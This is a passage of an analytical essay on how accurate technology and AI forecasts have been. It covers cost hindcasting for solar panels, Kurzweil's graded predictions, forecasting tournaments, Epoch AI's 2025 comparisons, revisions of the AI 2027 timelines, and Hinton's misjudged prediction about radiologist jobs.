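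The measured record also depends on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five and counted only one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90 per cent of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The loudest predictions are usually the boldest, so these results don't show that AI forecasters in general are too optimistic. In surveys that put the same questions to large groups, respondents mostly underestimated progress. Grading by hit or miss also treats a prediction that comes true three months late like one that never comes true.

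### Costs that fall steadily

The best evidence that some technological progress is predictable comes from prices. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected price histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. They then picked dates in the past, projected prices forward from each date using only the average yearly change over the previous six years, and compared the projections with actual prices. This method, called hindcasting, produced more than 6,000 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead.

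In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecast can therefore go wrong in two ways. New shocks push the cost off course, and the forecaster may have misjudged the steady part, an error that grows with every year of the projection. If the forecaster has seen m yearly changes, the average squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

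τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the expression rises from 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead to 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the expression, so it grows about ninefold. With 33 past changes, it grows less than sixfold.

The actual forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than in this simplest version because one year of fast improvement tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter to the model to account for this and chose its value to fit the errors. The model's fit to the size of the errors is therefore partly built in, but it also predicted fairly well how they grow over time, which was a real success.

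The table applies their forecasting method to solar panels, using 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. Prices are in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Central forecast | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The top of the 2030 range is about sixty times the bottom, but the forecast is still useful because it gives only a 5 per cent chance that solar panels will cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. No one could have made that forecast for coal, whose price has shown no long-term trend for 150 years. By the end of 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt. The method's central forecast for that year was 27 cents, so prices had fallen faster than predicted, though they were still within the forecast range.

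However, Farmer and Lafond picked their 53 technologies knowing how each one's cost had changed. They left out nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost had risen. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies to leave out, so the method probably works less well for someone choosing among new ones. Experts did no better on nuclear power, and for decades they underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

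Farmer and Lafond found that projections of past trends were slightly too optimistic over longer periods. If the loop between tools and minds had been accelerating progress within each technology, the projections should have been too pessimistic. Individual technologies seem to improve at fairly steady rates, though the rates differ enormously. The cost of transistors fell by nearly 40 per cent a year, and the cost of milk by about 2 per cent. Overall progress could still accelerate if people keep moving to technologies that improve faster, as Kurzweil argues they do. Other researchers have found that computing as a whole improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

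### Long-range forecasts and Kurzweil's record

Most technology forecasts are about events, such as the first commercial fusion plant, that have no price history. Carie Mullins and her colleagues reviewed hundreds of past forecasts in studies published in 2012 and 2013. Of the nine features they examined, only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Events were as likely to arrive earlier than forecast as later, contrary to the common belief that forecasters always expect them too soon.

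Richard Albright (2002) checked one famous list, published in 1967, of a hundred innovations Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by 2000. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. The figure was about 80 per cent for computing and communications, and Albright thought this was because those fields had followed long, steady trends. His explanation fits well with the evidence on prices.

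Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded in 2019 that old long-range forecasts teach surprisingly little about how good people are at long-range forecasting. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and many used wording so loose that a reviewer had to decide what they meant. Kahn and Wiener, for example, called the items on their list "very likely" without saying what share they expected to come true. The label would fit well if 80 per cent did, but poorly if fewer than half did.

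Kurzweil has made more predictions for specific dates than almost anybody, so his record should be easier to check. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86 per cent, as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and they rated about 42 per cent as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, the volunteers rated more than half as simply false.

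Some of the gap between 86 and 42 per cent comes from different readings of the same prediction. Kurzweil predicted that a 1,000-dollar personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. This was right if the graphics chip is counted, but more than ten times too high for the main processor alone. Other predictions were wrong on any reading. He expected people to dictate most of their text to a computer, but dictation software became very good only some years later, and most people still type.

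An accuracy of 42 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how surprising the predictions were. Predicting in 1999 that people would carry wireless computers deserves more credit than predicting that they would drive cars. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so his predictions cannot be given a Brier score. The sharp fall in accuracy from his predictions for 2009 to those for 2019 is more informative, because he made both sets in the same book using the same method. It suggests that his forecasts were useful for closer to ten years than twenty. In 2005 he predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045, forty years ahead.

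### Dates for superhuman machines

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. If he meant 60 per cent, his Brier score is 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a forecast of 50 per cent. If he meant 90 per cent, it is 0.81. He was more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow once such a machine existed, writing that it would "unquestionably" happen.

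In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. It is harder to say when the prediction about the theorem came true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, but AI did not settle any of mathematics' most famous open problems until 2026.

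Vinge's forecast has not yet failed. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and it did not arrive before 2005. He also said that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, which meant by 2023. That claim is almost impossible to check, because people could have the means without knowing it or using them. The forecast for 2030 may be hard to judge too. AI now proves theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, yet AI companies still employ human researchers because the models do some of the researchers' work badly. If the same is true in 2030, people will disagree about whether Vinge was right.

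Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, no matter when they were made. Experts and amateurs made similar predictions. A date that far off is close enough to excite people, but the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone can check it. This pattern is a good reason to distrust predictions that human-level AI is about twenty years away, but it doesn't show that it will never arrive.

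### What forecasters expected of AI

Simon and Newell expected machines to do important mathematics decades too soon, but most errors in recent forecasts have come from expecting progress too late. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI released a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

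In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful test with 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting political events. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and experts had given 8.6 per cent. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts gave 24.6 per cent.

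The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 to 4.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, but it cost 7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So these forecasters didn't have a general bias against new technology. They seem to have expected both fields to progress at a similar, moderate pace, but one progressed much faster and the other hardly progressed.

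Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which simple rules predict well. It also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the long-term risk of a catastrophe. A good record over three years is therefore weak evidence about who is right about the singularity.

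In one survey, people who followed AI closely did much better. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting very powerful AI by 2040, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
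| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems fixed | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

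The second figures for mathematics and software are scores from after OpenAI announced its o3 model, so some respondents knew that a large jump had just happened. Respondents were also forecasting only a year ahead. Their success shows that AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, can be quite predictable over a short period, at least to people who follow the field.

The errors grew over two years. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of the same hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow forecasters, but AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as small, though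 on a steady trend of this kind it is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger gives some of the same people a less favorable assessment, but both can be right. A company head who predicts that agents will "join the workforce" by December may miss that date and still look far-sighted two years later.

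The most closely watched recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered that the most likely single year, but thought there was a better than even chance that it would take somewhat longer. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the predictions for 2025. Where progress could be measured, it had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75. Models improved at fixing software more slowly than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo had some incentive to grade their own work kindly, but they published a result that counted against them. The forecast was still closer than those of most experts, though many readers had called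 it science fiction.

### When forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project, which produced that scenario, revises its dates every few months. After moving them later, it began to move them earlier. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

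Less than three months later, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason for the revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

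The news site Nextgov/FCW reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

A large revision can be reasonable and isn't necessarily a sign of poor forecasting. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure of a model that gives some event a 4 per cent chance, and 10 per cent sure of another that gives it a 50 per cent chance. If the event happens, your confidence in the second model should rise from 10 to 58 per cent, and barely changing your view would be a mistake. But events given a 4 per cent chance should happen only about one time in 25. If they keep happening more often than that, the forecaster was too confident.

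Forecasters who expect to give an earlier date next time should give it now, so revisions to good forecasts should go both ways, without a predictable pattern. The project's revisions went both ways overall, but all three in 2026 were towards earlier dates. The group might have been too slow to accept what was happening, a common error among forecasters, but three revisions are too few to be sure.

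The methods behind the November forecast are also not all independent. Lifland and colleagues used six or so, most of which point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But several start from METR's estimate or from what AI companies report about themselves, so an error there would affect them together. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old pace. At 1.3, with four-fifths of the increase due to AI, AI's own contribution would be a speedup of about 1.24, barely above the 1.2 that the group uses in one calculation for May 2026. There would then have been little acceleration to extrapolate, and the group could move its dates later again, which would be as reasonable as moving them earlier was.

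Quiggin joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. Many of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected fit the joke, but recent ones fit it poorly because those forecasters have been moving their predicted dates earlier. Quiggin made a better argument in his 2005 review of Kurzweil, where he wrote that computing was racing ahead but progress elsewhere had "slowed to a crawl". His review copy had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

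By the end of November, Quiggin sounded less certain. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, superintelligent agents arrive and AI takes over the economy. In the other, AI radically changes a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leaves others mostly as they were. He finds the second a little more plausible but adds that "no one can tell for sure". He now mostly agrees with the AI Futures Project about what AI can do to mathematics, but disagrees about how far the change will spread, and benchmark scores provide little evidence on that question. Both views should be easier to judge by the start of 2028, because the project has given a date and probabilities that people can score.

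### Radiologists and the difference between ability and effect

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that computers would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right that computers would learn to read scans. In 2020 a team at Google reported a system that found cancer in breast scans better than six radiologists did, and hospitals now use hundreds of programs for particular diseases.

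He was wrong about demand for radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned 48 per cent more than in 2015. Most AI programs for radiology look for one condition in one kind of scan. Radiologists also spend much of their time talking to patients and other doctors, and regulators and insurers usually want a person to be responsible for the result. When scans become quicker and cheaper to read, doctors order more of them.

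A forecaster could have predicted the programs' accuracy by extending a trend in test scores. Predicting the number of radiology jobs would have required knowing what else radiologists do, how the law would treat a machine's mistake and how many more scans doctors would want. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison were also close on most of the tests, but they expected half as much revenue as AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as pollsters found. Revenue is as easy to measure as a test score, but it is harder to forecast because it depends on what millions of customers decide to do.

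Some forecasts of social effects have been accurate, mostly because they predicted very little change. Todd and most of the other forecasters he looked at correctly expected no large effect on total employment or economic output by now. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that assuming no change was hard to beat. But anyone following that rule would also have predicted no change in the year before any great upheaval, so its good record cannot be used to tell when one will come.
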